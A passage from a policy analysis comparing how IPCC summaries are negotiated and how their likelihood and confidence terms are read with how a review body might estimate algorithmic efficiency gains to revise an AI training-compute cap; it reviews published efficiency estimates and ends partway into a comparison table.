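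Authors sometimes add a hedge that governments question. Canada, supported by France, asked why the 2023 summary said that emissions "have been estimated to be" higher. An author explained that newer research had increased the uncertainty and that the softer verb would keep the sentence from looking dated. That is sensible, but the IPCC's scales don't cover verbs, so readers can see that the authors have become less sure but not by how much.

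A range can also mislead when it is given without a best estimate. The 2023 draft gave a range for the warming that current policies would cause, and the EU pointed out that the best estimate was much nearer the top than the bottom. The approved text puts the best estimate first, at 3.2°C, with the range of 2.2–3.5°C in brackets. Someone who saw only the range might have assumed a middle value of about 2.9°C.

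### How much changes between draft and approval

Individual disputes don't show how common such changes are. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with final texts for the eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments. It started from the draft that governments received for written comment, so its totals include changes IPCC authors made before each approval session. All eight summaries grew, by 17% to 53%. Those of the fifth assessment grew from an average of about 8,300 words to about 10,500.

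Mach and colleagues also classified every revision to the 2014 summary on impacts, assigning each up to two purposes. The summary's authors made 598 of the 886 revisions before the session, in response to the written comments, and the other 288 during it. The category closest to grading, "degree of qualification", accounted for about 6% of the purposes during the session and 5% before it. Delegates' requests more often led the authors to add examples or make a passage more relevant to policy, each accounting for 15% of the purposes in the session.

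These figures suggest that governments spend little of a session changing how strongly a finding is hedged. But the study counts all revisions equally, so taking "very high confidence" off a headline would count the same as adding a "may" to a table. Mach and colleagues also relied on their own knowledge of why people had made each change. One of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group that wrote the summary, and he has called the approval process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Their involvement let them classify changes an outsider could not have explained, but it also meant they were partly assessing their own work.

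Mach and colleagues looked separately at politically sensitive passages in the fifth assessment. Some of these grew a great deal and others nearly vanished.

| Subject | Words in draft | Words approved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed temperature rise | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| The apparent slowdown in warming | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions and temperature targets | 145 | 275 | +90% |
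| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| International cooperation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on the aim of the UN climate convention | 156 | 0 | deleted |

The passage on cumulative emissions was approved in 2013 despite strong opposition from China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, and was among the last parts of that year's summary to pass, according to *Changing climate change*. It linked temperature to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, which implies a fixed budget for any temperature target. The scientists who drafted it had heard that some governments disliked the idea and had prepared the text of the underlying chapter with objections in mind.

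Governments removed more from the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, deleting most of its section on international cooperation and three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. This material bore directly on the Paris Agreement negotiations, and several governments did not want it in an approved document.

Mach and colleagues also divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. The ratio was 0.47 for the April 2007 summary on impacts and 0.33 for the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, but no higher than 0.17 for the other six summaries. The approval sessions for those two summaries were unusually tense. The tension may have caused the deletions, or the authors may have rewritten so much beforehand that delegates arrived annoyed. Mach and colleagues could not tell which, and both may be true.

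Deleting a passage would probably do more damage under a compute cap than in a climate report. When governments fail to agree on a passage about climate treaties, the IPCC publishes a shorter summary. If a review body could not get its estimate of algorithmic efficiency approved, governments would have no agreed basis for lowering the cap. The cap would stay where it was and loosen in effect as algorithms improved. A government that wanted a looser cap could therefore get one by blocking the sentence, without having to win the argument about the estimate.

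### Whether politics changes the science

John Houghton, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on the physical science, wrote in 2007 that nobody had added or changed wording in the summaries for political or ideological reasons. Field has similarly defended the 2014 impacts summary as entirely consistent with the science.

The narrow claim that approved sentences agree with the chapters holds up fairly well. The authors can refuse changes, and in 2021 and 2023 they often did, but some of the changes they accepted stretched the evidence. In 2021 the draft said that climate change was affecting weather extremes in "every inhabited region". The United States and Ireland asked to delete "inhabited". The authors pointed out that their assessment mainly covered inhabited regions, but they agreed to delete the word, which extended the claim to places they had assessed less.

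Houghton's claim about motives is much harder to defend. During the 2023 session, Germany and France wanted the summary to mention the obstacles to removing carbon dioxide from the air. Saudi Arabia warned that it would then demand similar language about solar power and other renewables. Whether carbon removal faces obstacles doesn't depend on what the summary says about solar power, so this was bargaining. De Pryck describes approval sessions as mostly argument and compromise, with some bargaining. She also cites earlier research that found the United States and Saudi Arabia repeatedly tried to focus the IPCC's early debates on the remaining uncertainties to delay action.

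Hughes accepts that the need to match the chapters limits what delegates can do, but she finds that it doesn't always stop them from making sentences vaguer or removing them. This is a serious weakness in Houghton's defence, because authors can check only the sentences that remain in the summary against the chapters. If findings are left out, readers can get a poor idea of what the report found even when every line of the summary is accurate.

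Participants in the 2014 approval session drew different conclusions. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions, regretted the loss of material on past climate policies. He still rejected the charge that the document had become a summary "by policymakers", according to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*. The economist Robert Stavins, an author who publicly criticised the session, later complained that the press had exaggerated his criticism. In Resources' *Understanding the IPCC: An Important Follow-Up*, he said it applied to only one section of the summary.

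Political pressure doesn't always make a summary worse. Hughes points out that the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom supplied 34% of the authors who drafted the summaries of the fifth and sixth assessments. Delegates from developing countries use the approval session to challenge how those authors have framed the problem. De Pryck, despite her criticism, thinks most government comments make the text clearer.

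Nobody can settle the question of motives from the public record, because most of the hard bargaining happens in private. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the 2023 session covers only the plenary. Disputed paragraphs repeatedly went to contact groups and came back reworded, and delegates approved them without further discussion. The trades behind the new wording are not public, and few intermediate drafts are released. For most sessions, there is also no second account as detailed as the Bulletin's to check it against.

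Timing also matters. The 2023 session finished two days late, after many delegates from developing countries had left to catch their flights. India called the process "compromised". With few people still in the room, the United States and Saudi Arabia both urged the session to accept the authors' text for one finding. Delegates approved it, though the same sentence might have taken hours to approve on the first day.

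### Why governments find approved text hard to disown

Governments put up with all this partly because approval changes what they can say afterwards. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit that every government had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". De Pryck describes a general expectation that governments will not dispute an approved summary elsewhere, especially in the UN climate negotiations. No treaty requires them to accept the findings, but a government that could have objected to a sentence and didn't will find it awkward to call it unfounded later. Campaign groups have also used approved summaries as evidence in court.

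Approved wording also serves as precedent inside the IPCC. When Saudi Arabia and India asked for a definition of "best estimate" in 2023, Lee answered that governments had already approved the term in an earlier summary. The authors gave similar answers throughout the session. Relying on precedent protects a finding from attack, but it can also preserve older wording after the evidence has changed.

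Approving a summary does not always commit a government to the report's findings. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but stated in the record of the meeting that its approval did not mean it endorsed all of the findings. At the UN climate conference that followed, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to let governments formally "welcome" the report because they feared others would use it to demand stronger action.

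Governments could do the same with a compute cap. A government that had approved a finding on algorithmic efficiency would struggle to dispute the measurement later, but it could still refuse to lower the cap and say that it judged the risk differently. If the agreement instead lowered the cap automatically once governments approved a new estimate, they would lose that option and have more reason to fight over the estimate itself. The scientists' grade would then probably come under more pressure than most IPCC grades do.

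## How the terms are used and understood

An approved sentence can be consistent with the chapters behind it and still mislead a reader who doesn't know that "likely" means a probability of 66–100%. Counts of how often IPCC authors use each term can't show that the panel is too cautious, though some researchers have drawn that conclusion from them. Experiments on how readers interpret the terms give firmer evidence, and they support printing the numbers beside the words.

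### Counting the terms

*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counts 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in the physical-science volume of the fifth assessment report, excluding the introductory chapter. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were low to medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". "Very high confidence" and "virtually certain" were rare throughout the volume.

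Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative" and offer three explanations. The IPCC's rules encourage authors to report unlikely outcomes and allow them to state established facts without grading them. The climate is also complicated, so a single well-understood effect can have many poorly understood causes. Finally, they suspect that attacks from people who reject climate science have made authors afraid to overstate their findings.

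The first two explanations are also reasons to doubt that the count measures caution at all. The 2013 summary states as fact, without a grade, that the climate system has taken up extra energy since the Industrial Revolution. It then grades ten separate influences on the energy balance, four with high or very high confidence and six with low or medium confidence. A count of grades includes those ten but leaves out the ungraded statement, which the authors were surest of. Only 10 of the 19 boxed headline statements in that summary contain any grade.

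Another count of the same assessment cycle gives nearly the opposite impression. In *The Evolution of Communicating the Uncertainty of Climate Change to Policymakers*, Molina and Abadal (2021) studied summaries from the second report to the fifth and found that the share of statements with high or very high certainty rose from 32.8% in 1995 to 70.2% in 2014. For the fifth cycle, they used the Synthesis Report's summary, which covers more than physical science, so the two results should differ somewhat. They also counted "likely" and even "more likely than not" as high certainty, while Herrando-Pérez and colleagues put "likely" third on a scale of six.

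Molina and Abadal also coded "very unlikely" in the fifth report as very low certainty. This is a mistake, because authors who call an outcome very unlikely are at least 90% sure it won't happen. Under this coding, the 2021 edit from "extremely likely to remain below 2°C" to "extremely unlikely" to exceed it would have moved that finding from the highest certainty category to the lowest. The starting figure is also uncertain, because the IPCC had no common terms in 1995 and Molina and Abadal had to decide how much certainty phrases such as "are broadly consistent" expressed.

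The physical-science volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment appears to express more confidence than that of the fifth. According to Quartz's *The world’s climate scientists are showing a lot more confidence*, "low confidence" fell from about 20% of confidence statements to 6%, and "high confidence" rose from 36% to 56%. The impacts volume shows no such general rise on climate and security. Scartozzi (2022), in *How Robust is the Evidence on Climate Security?*, found 81 graded statements on the subject in the fifth report and 358 in the sixth, but their confidence levels had moved slightly towards the middle. Scartozzi suggests that researchers had moved into newer areas where evidence was still thin. The subset of statements on conflict, violence and peace grew from 12 to 148 and expressed more confidence than before.

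A summary can also sound more certain than the full report because its authors leave out less certain findings. Janzwood counted certainty terms in the three special reports of 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice. Low-certainty terms were fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the summaries. All 14 authors and IPCC officials Janzwood interviewed thought a summary should concentrate on the most robust knowledge. One pointed out that governments could reasonably ask why they were being told about low-confidence findings.

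Leaving out low-confidence findings would be a bad habit for a body that revised a compute cap. Before choosing a safety margin, governments would need to know that efficiency might be rising much faster than the main estimate, even if that possibility deserved only low confidence.

### Whether the grades were right

These counts of terms don't include outcomes, so they can't be used to judge whether the grades were right. That would require collecting many findings graded "likely" and checking how many came true. The term was too weak if nearly all of them did, and too strong if only half did. Without outcomes, there is no way to distinguish a cautious panel from one that faces hard questions and grades them accurately.

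There is evidence that the IPCC has both understated and overstated the effects of climate change. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues cite research that puts the lower limits for sea-level rise more than 10 cm above the IPCC's. The fourth assessment report called it "very likely" that the Himalayan glaciers would melt completely by 2035, but the intended date was about three centuries later. A count of certainty terms would include this error among the report's more certain findings.

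Confidence grades are harder to check than likelihood grades because "medium confidence" doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. A review body for compute could at least test its likelihood grades sooner than the IPCC can. Many climate projections run to 2100, but a forecast of next year's compute requirements could be compared with new models within a year or two.

### What readers think "likely" means

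Earlier research, including *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por), found that Americans misread the IPCC's likelihood terms. Budescu, Por and colleagues then tested 25 samples of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). They obtained almost 11,000 valid responses, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper written for an IPCC meeting on communication.

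Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, which used the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". For each sentence, they estimated the probability the authors had in mind and gave the lowest and highest probabilities the sentence could mean. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group saw the sentences as the IPCC had printed them, with the table that defines the terms. The other saw the numbers in the sentence itself, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)".

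The table gives the share of estimates that fell within the IPCC's range.

| Term | IPCC range | Words in the sentence, definitions in a table | Words and numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people's estimates were much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the sentence contained only words, about four in five estimates for "very likely" were below 90%, and about three in five for "likely" were below 66%, the lower limits of the IPCC's ranges for those terms. These participants had the definitions available, so publishing a table with the report is not enough to prevent this.

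Readers' interpretations of all four terms were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the sentence included the numbers. Overall, the share of readings that matched those definitions rose from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Budescu adds that participants distinguished the terms better and gave narrower ranges, and that people reading in different languages agreed more closely.

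"Likely" is easier to get right by luck than "very likely" because it covers 34 percentage points rather than 10. A number picked at random from 0 to 100 would fall in the "likely" range about a third of the time, so 38% is a poor result.

Most of the misreading also remained when numbers were added. Even with "greater than 90%" in the sentence, 63% of estimates for "very likely" were lower than that. These people can hardly have been confused about what the term meant. They may have been reporting how much they believed the claim themselves, and one of the researchers said that people's opinions influenced their answers. If so, clearer wording can fix only part of the problem.

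### The case for printing numbers

Budescu recommends printing a numerical range with every likelihood term. Authors with better evidence could print a narrower range, such as "likely (65–75%)". Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call giving numbers alongside the words an essential minimum.

Many people prefer words because a number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. That is a fair objection to "93%", but not to "90–100%", which is no more precise than "very likely", the term it defines. However, Herrando-Pérez and colleagues think people judge a "likely" event by the bottom of its range, and ask whether passengers would care about the upper figure if a plane had a 66–100% chance of crashing. Printing "66–100%" could therefore lead readers to focus on 66%, even when the authors thought 85% was closer. Budescu's narrower ranges would reduce this effect.

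Budescu would also change the definitions so that they match everyday usage and don't overlap. He and other researchers worked out new boundaries from the American sample's answers, then applied them to the Australian and British answers. About 40% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the IPCC's.

The proposal to change the ranges is harder to defend. Much of the improvement presumably comes from widening "very likely" and "very unlikely", which makes the terms easier to interpret correctly but less informative. "Very likely" would also have different meanings in old and new reports, which would cause trouble because governments treat previously approved wording as precedent. Printing the existing ranges avoids both problems.

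### An efficiency finding with and without numbers

If a review body using the IPCC's likelihood scale wrote, "It is very likely that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance is falling at least twofold a year," it would mean that the chance of a slower fall was no more than 10%.

A delegate who took "very likely" to mean 70% would put the chance of a slower fall at 30%, three times the maximum under the IPCC's definition. If the proposal were to halve the cap every year, that delegate would see a 30% risk of tightening it faster than efficiency gains justified, and might reasonably ask for a gentler schedule. The two sides would then be arguing about policy because they understood the term differently.

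Adding "(90–100%)" after "very likely" would raise the share of readers who understood the term correctly from about 19% to 37%, if they treated sentences about algorithmic efficiency as Budescu's participants treated climate sentences. The position of the numbers would also matter, because a hurried reader could take "a very likely (90–100%) twofold fall" to mean a fall of 90–100%. Saudi Arabia's delegation similarly mixed up a share and a probability in 2021. "There is a 90–100% chance that the compute needed is falling at least twofold a year" is longer but harder to misread.

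The pull towards 50% could also lead readers to want a lower cap. If the report also said that a fall of more than tenfold a year was "very unlikely", many readers would take that to mean a 20% or 30% chance instead of less than 10%, and would worry more than the authors did about very fast progress. Someone who misread both sentences would think the estimate was much less certain than the authors believed.

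### Confidence grades have no numbers to print

Budescu's remedy of printing a numerical range beside each term can be applied to "likely" but not to "high confidence", because the 2010 note gives confidence levels no numerical meaning. Janzwood found that confidence terms made up 79%, 94% and 98.5% of the uncertainty terms in the summaries of the three special reports. Few of the authors had worked on the physical-science volumes, which use likelihood terms more, but printed ranges would have clarified only a small fraction of the terms in these reports.

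People still attach numbers to the IPCC's confidence levels. In 2021, Quartz told its readers that "very high confidence" meant a 9 out of 10 chance, a definition the IPCC had dropped in 2010. A confidence level may also change how people interpret a likelihood term printed next to it.

Readers have difficulty inferring a sentence's confidence grade when it isn't printed. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 graded sentences from the sixth assessment and hid the grades on 300 of them. They asked three college-educated volunteers, none of them scientists, to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence. The volunteers were right 36% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a scale from 0 for low to 3 for very high, they gave low-confidence sentences an average of 1.46 and medium-confidence ones 1.50, and they did not distinguish high from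 very high.

Three volunteers are a small sample, but a computer classifier trained on thousands of the other sentences did not do much better. It reached 54% in a later study, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). If a journalist or minister quotes a finding without its grade, the audience probably can't infer the grade from the wording.

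Chatbots may not reliably restore a missing confidence grade either. Without web search, the best language model in the 2025 study identified 48.7% of the hidden grades, and most of the models tested were overconfident, particularly about low- and medium-confidence findings. With web search, the best score was 89.3%, but the model may have looked up the answers, since the IPCC's reports are online. Newer models may do better without web search.

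### Whether negotiators read the terms better

Budescu's participants were members of the public who read eight sentences. Government delegates have technical advisers and may spend hours on a single line, so they probably understand the terms better. His percentages should not be applied directly to delegates.

The IPCC authors Janzwood interviewed had been trained to use the confidence and likelihood terms, but they disagreed about what the terms meant. Most thought a likelihood term reported the result of a particular model or analysis, which they would still have to judge separately. One thought that "very likely" and "very confident" expressed similar levels of trust. They also disagreed about whether a likelihood term on its own implies high confidence, although Mastrandrea and colleagues had made that the general rule.

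Some governments also seem to doubt that officials at home will understand the words, since several asked for the 2021 summary to include the number in "more than a 50% likelihood". Even more people would read an approved cap, including ministers, company lawyers and journalists who had not attended the session. Most of these readers would have no more training in the terms than Budescu's participants.

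Translation would add to the difficulty, especially for a cap that depended on the United States and China. Chinese readers' interpretations differ more from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' do, and vary more from person to person. Printed numbers should help, since they made interpretations more alike across the 17 languages that Budescu and his colleagues tested.

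## Estimates from published models, benchmarks and prices

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency come from models that other people have trained. Researchers collect each model's training compute, release date and score on some test, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute, and attribute the rest to better methods and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technical progress, as the part of economic growth that extra inputs don't explain. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore causes an error in the efficiency estimate.

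Researchers can draw a line through the models that reach a given score with the least compute and see how fast that compute falls, or they can fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time. Epoch AI points out that data for both methods is scarce. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, and most tests become too easy within a few years.

### The baseline for 2012 to 2023

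Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, by fitting a statistical model, that the compute requirement halves about every 8 months. They gathered more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and 231 had all the information they needed. They measured performance by perplexity on three standard text datasets, two of them from Wikipedia.

They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it was trained on:

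*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, and perplexity is calculated from it. *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*.

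This formula has no dates in it, so Ho and colleagues replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" values that grow over time:

*N*_eff = *N* × e^(*α′*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*_eff = *D* × e^(*β′*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y* is the year of publication, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *α′* and *β′* are the rates at which methods improve. A model published later then performs as if it were larger and had more data. Effective size doubles in *T*_N = ln 2/*α′* years and effective data in *T*_D = ln 2/*β′* years. Since compute depends on size times data, effective compute doubles in a time *T*_C given by

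1/*T*_C = 1/*T*_N + 1/*T*_D

For example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, which is the same as the compute requirement halving every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this model. They tested each by leaving out one observation at a time and checking how well the rest predicted it. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months.

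It is hard to separate algorithmic improvements from added compute with this method because developers increased both at the same time. The method also cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data. When Ho and colleagues left out transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models today, the estimated halving time hardly changed, at 8.8 months. But the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the remaining data could not show whether efficiency had risen.

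The trend implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues found no gain that large in their data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scales. Their training experiments accounted for less than 10-fold, and their survey of other research added another factor of less than 10.

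The model also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers can differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need for the same capability. If efficiency grows 3 times a year, a gap that size equals almost four years of progress. If the mix of developers in the data changes over time, differences between them can be mistaken for progress or can hide it. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

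### Why the study has two intervals

The preprint of the 2024 study gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A lower confidence level alone would have narrowed the interval, so something else must also have changed.

| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
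| Preferred statistical model | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3–11.3) |
| Several statistical models combined | 7.8 months (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7–22.5) |
| Interval in the abstract | 5–14 months | 2–22 months |

The preprint and conference abstracts differ mainly in which result they report. The preprint's abstract gave the interval from the preferred model, while the conference abstract gave the interval from several models combined. The preprint had already reported a combined interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, so most of the extra width in the conference abstract reflects structural uncertainty, in this case doubt about which formula is right.

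The combined interval also became somewhat wider between versions. The preprint combined the ten models that predicted best, and Ho and colleagues later added some that predicted less well. According to Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author, has since said that updated data had widened the interval. He also reports that Whitfill found a bug in the code that made little difference to the results. The main text of the conference paper doesn't explain why the preferred estimate fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months.

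A review body would need to resolve two inconsistencies in the conference paper. The wider interval is a 90% interval in the abstract but a 95% interval in the body. The labels on the preferred and combined estimates also appear to be swapped in one graph.

The two intervals look more different when expressed as yearly factors. The preprint's interval runs from about 1.8 to 6.3, and the conference paper's from about 1.5 to 64. Rounding matters at the fast end, where a halving time of 2 months gives a yearly factor of 64 but the unrounded 1.7 months gives 133. Ho and colleagues say that there is reason to be sceptical of such fast rates and that they included them for transparency.

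Policymakers may know only the narrower interval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, cites a 2024 study for gains of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the preprint's interval. Epoch AI's web summary of the paper still gave 5 to 14 months in May 2026.

### From predicting text to passing tests

A low perplexity doesn't show whether a model can write software or answer a chemistry question. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, test such abilities more directly, but each is useful for only a short time. Current models get nearly everything right on the tests that challenged GPT-2, which would score zero on today's hardest mathematics benchmark.

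*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit 1,324 known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared through other models scored on benchmarks from both sets.

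They related capability *C* to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by the factor

*g* = e^(Δ*b*/*k*)

Estimating *k* required models that differed in compute but shared the same methods and data. Enough information was available on three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so *g* was about 6. Including error margins, the estimates of *g* across the three generations ranged from 1 to 50.

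Small errors in *k* change the estimate a lot because *k* is in the exponent. If *b* rises by 0.3 a year, a *k* of 0.20 gives a yearly factor of 4.5, and a *k* of 0.12 gives 12. The first two generations of Llama gave about 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gave about 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their central estimate therefore depends on twelve models from one company.

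They also tried other choices:

- Including distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, gave about 5 times a year.
- Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gave about 9 times, with a range of 3 to 40.
- Estimating *k* from all the models at once gave about 20 times, with a range of 7 to 40.
- Looking directly for newer models that matched older ones with less compute gave a median of about 10 times, with a range of 2 to 400.

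All but the last assume that *k* stays constant over time, so that efficiency rises equally fast for small and large training runs. There was too little data to test this in detail.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

The main estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper is of frontier progress, the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods when compute is held constant. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with today's compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure, because researchers can compare the compute used by successive models that reach the same score.

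Followers can catch up faster because they already know the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT learned from. Distillation helps a developer match an existing model with less compute, but doesn't by itself let anyone surpass it.

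The better rate for adjusting a compute cap probably depends on whether a model with the dangerous capability already exists. If one does, other developers may be able to copy the capability below the cap, so the rate of catch-up progress is the better guide. If none exists, developers have no model to learn from, and the rate of frontier progress seems more relevant. This is an inference, since nobody has measured either rate under a cap.

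### The estimate of 60 times a year

MIRI's catch-up estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, is also the first author of the draft agreement with the 10²⁴ FLOP cap. He used Epoch AI's figures for training compute and an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages scores on ten benchmarks. For each five-point step of the index, he picked the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those models gave the yearly rate for that level.

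Compute fell by a factor of about 9 a year at 20 points, 17 at 30 points and almost 30,000 at 45 points. The last figure comes from six models released within seven months of each other, so it turns a short, steep drop into a yearly rate that nobody would expect to continue.

Scher's median across the levels was 16 times a year. He also calculated a weighted geometric mean of the rates, with weights based on his own judgement, which gave 57, or about 60. Without the 45-point level, and with his other weights unchanged, the mean would fall to about 25. The top of the range that Barnett quotes therefore depends heavily on the 45-point level, where the rate comes from a line fitted to six models.

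One critic objected that the result depended mainly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model will look like a big improvement over a wasteful one. The critic suggested giving separate rates for catching up with models like these and with more efficient ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

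Scher ran the analysis again without those two models. The weighted average fell to 44, and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause but thought this was a large change from removing so little data. The critic also pointed out that some versions of the analysis gave absurd results, including one rate above 10¹⁶ times a year. Scher agreed that the exact number wasn't reliable. Both thought 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress.

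Other problems could push the estimate up:

- Developers may train newer models specifically to do well on benchmarks, and test questions can leak into the training data.
- Newer models often reason at length before answering, which improves their scores but uses more compute each time they run. Scher compared two models from Alibaba, released about seven months apart. The newer one used about a eleventh of the training compute and was more capable, but produced about seven times as much text on the same tests.
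- Some efficient models are missing because their developers haven't published enough about them. OpenAI's o1 might have matched Grok 3 earlier and with less compute, which would make the later drop look less steep.

Scher's forecast for the following year was 20 times, lower than his headline figure, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. He also made a testable prediction that some model would score 65 on the index with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the end of September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 66 with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The critic, after a long argument with him about method, made a fairly similar forecast of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13 times less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

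### What falling prices show

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated efficiency from the cost of running models rather than training them. They multiplied the amount of text each model processed on a benchmark by the lowest price they could find, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and late 2025. For models offering the best value, that cost fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

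Some of that fall came from cheaper chips, and possibly from lower profit margins, rather than better methods. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then adjusted for hardware costs, which they took to be falling by 30% a year. That left a gain of 3.2 times a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. A mathematics benchmark gave almost the same result, 3.3 times.

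The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Using all the open-weight models with GPQA Diamond scores, instead of only the best-value ones, lowered the factor to 0.85, which would mean efficiency got slightly worse. Without the hardware adjustment, prices fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest-scoring group of models on that test and by a factor of 1.7 per year for the lowest.

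Price is also only a rough guide for a cap on training compute. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it for longer, which may use more training compute. Prices could then fall while the training compute that governments wanted to limit rises.

Even so, the figure is often set beside estimates of training efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of 8 months from the 2024 study, 7½ months from the price study and 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines the 2024 training estimate with the price estimate because they agree. The agreement is encouraging, but weaker than if several teams had measured the same thing. The 2024 estimate covers training before 2024 and leaves out later fine-tuning, the price estimate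 covers the cost of running newer models, and Amodei's is a guess.

### Estimates published in 2026

In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay, Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He tried to account for all training compute, including the reasoning training that earlier studies mostly missed. He chose the figure by judgement after reviewing other estimates, whose error margins together ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and suggested it might change from day to day. One of those estimates, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, was 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. Ho also calculated a rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year by comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which used similar training compute.

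*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports a 7.5-fold gain from progress shared by all developers over the whole period it covers, which is less than Ho's best guess for a single year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 7.5 leaves out gains specific to one developer. If those gains are large, a cap based only on shared progress could be too loose for the most efficient companies.

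Other work from 2026 mostly reuses older numbers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions the estimate of 6 times a year but uses 3 in its calculation, and describes the result as conservative. A low figure is cautious for predicting how capable AI will become, but less cautious for setting a cap, because it leaves the cap higher. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, showed no newer estimate of the yearly rate in late November 2026.

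### The estimates side by side

The table gives intervals as yearly factors, with halving times calculated from the central estimates where the source gave only a rate.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Halving time | Interval or range | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
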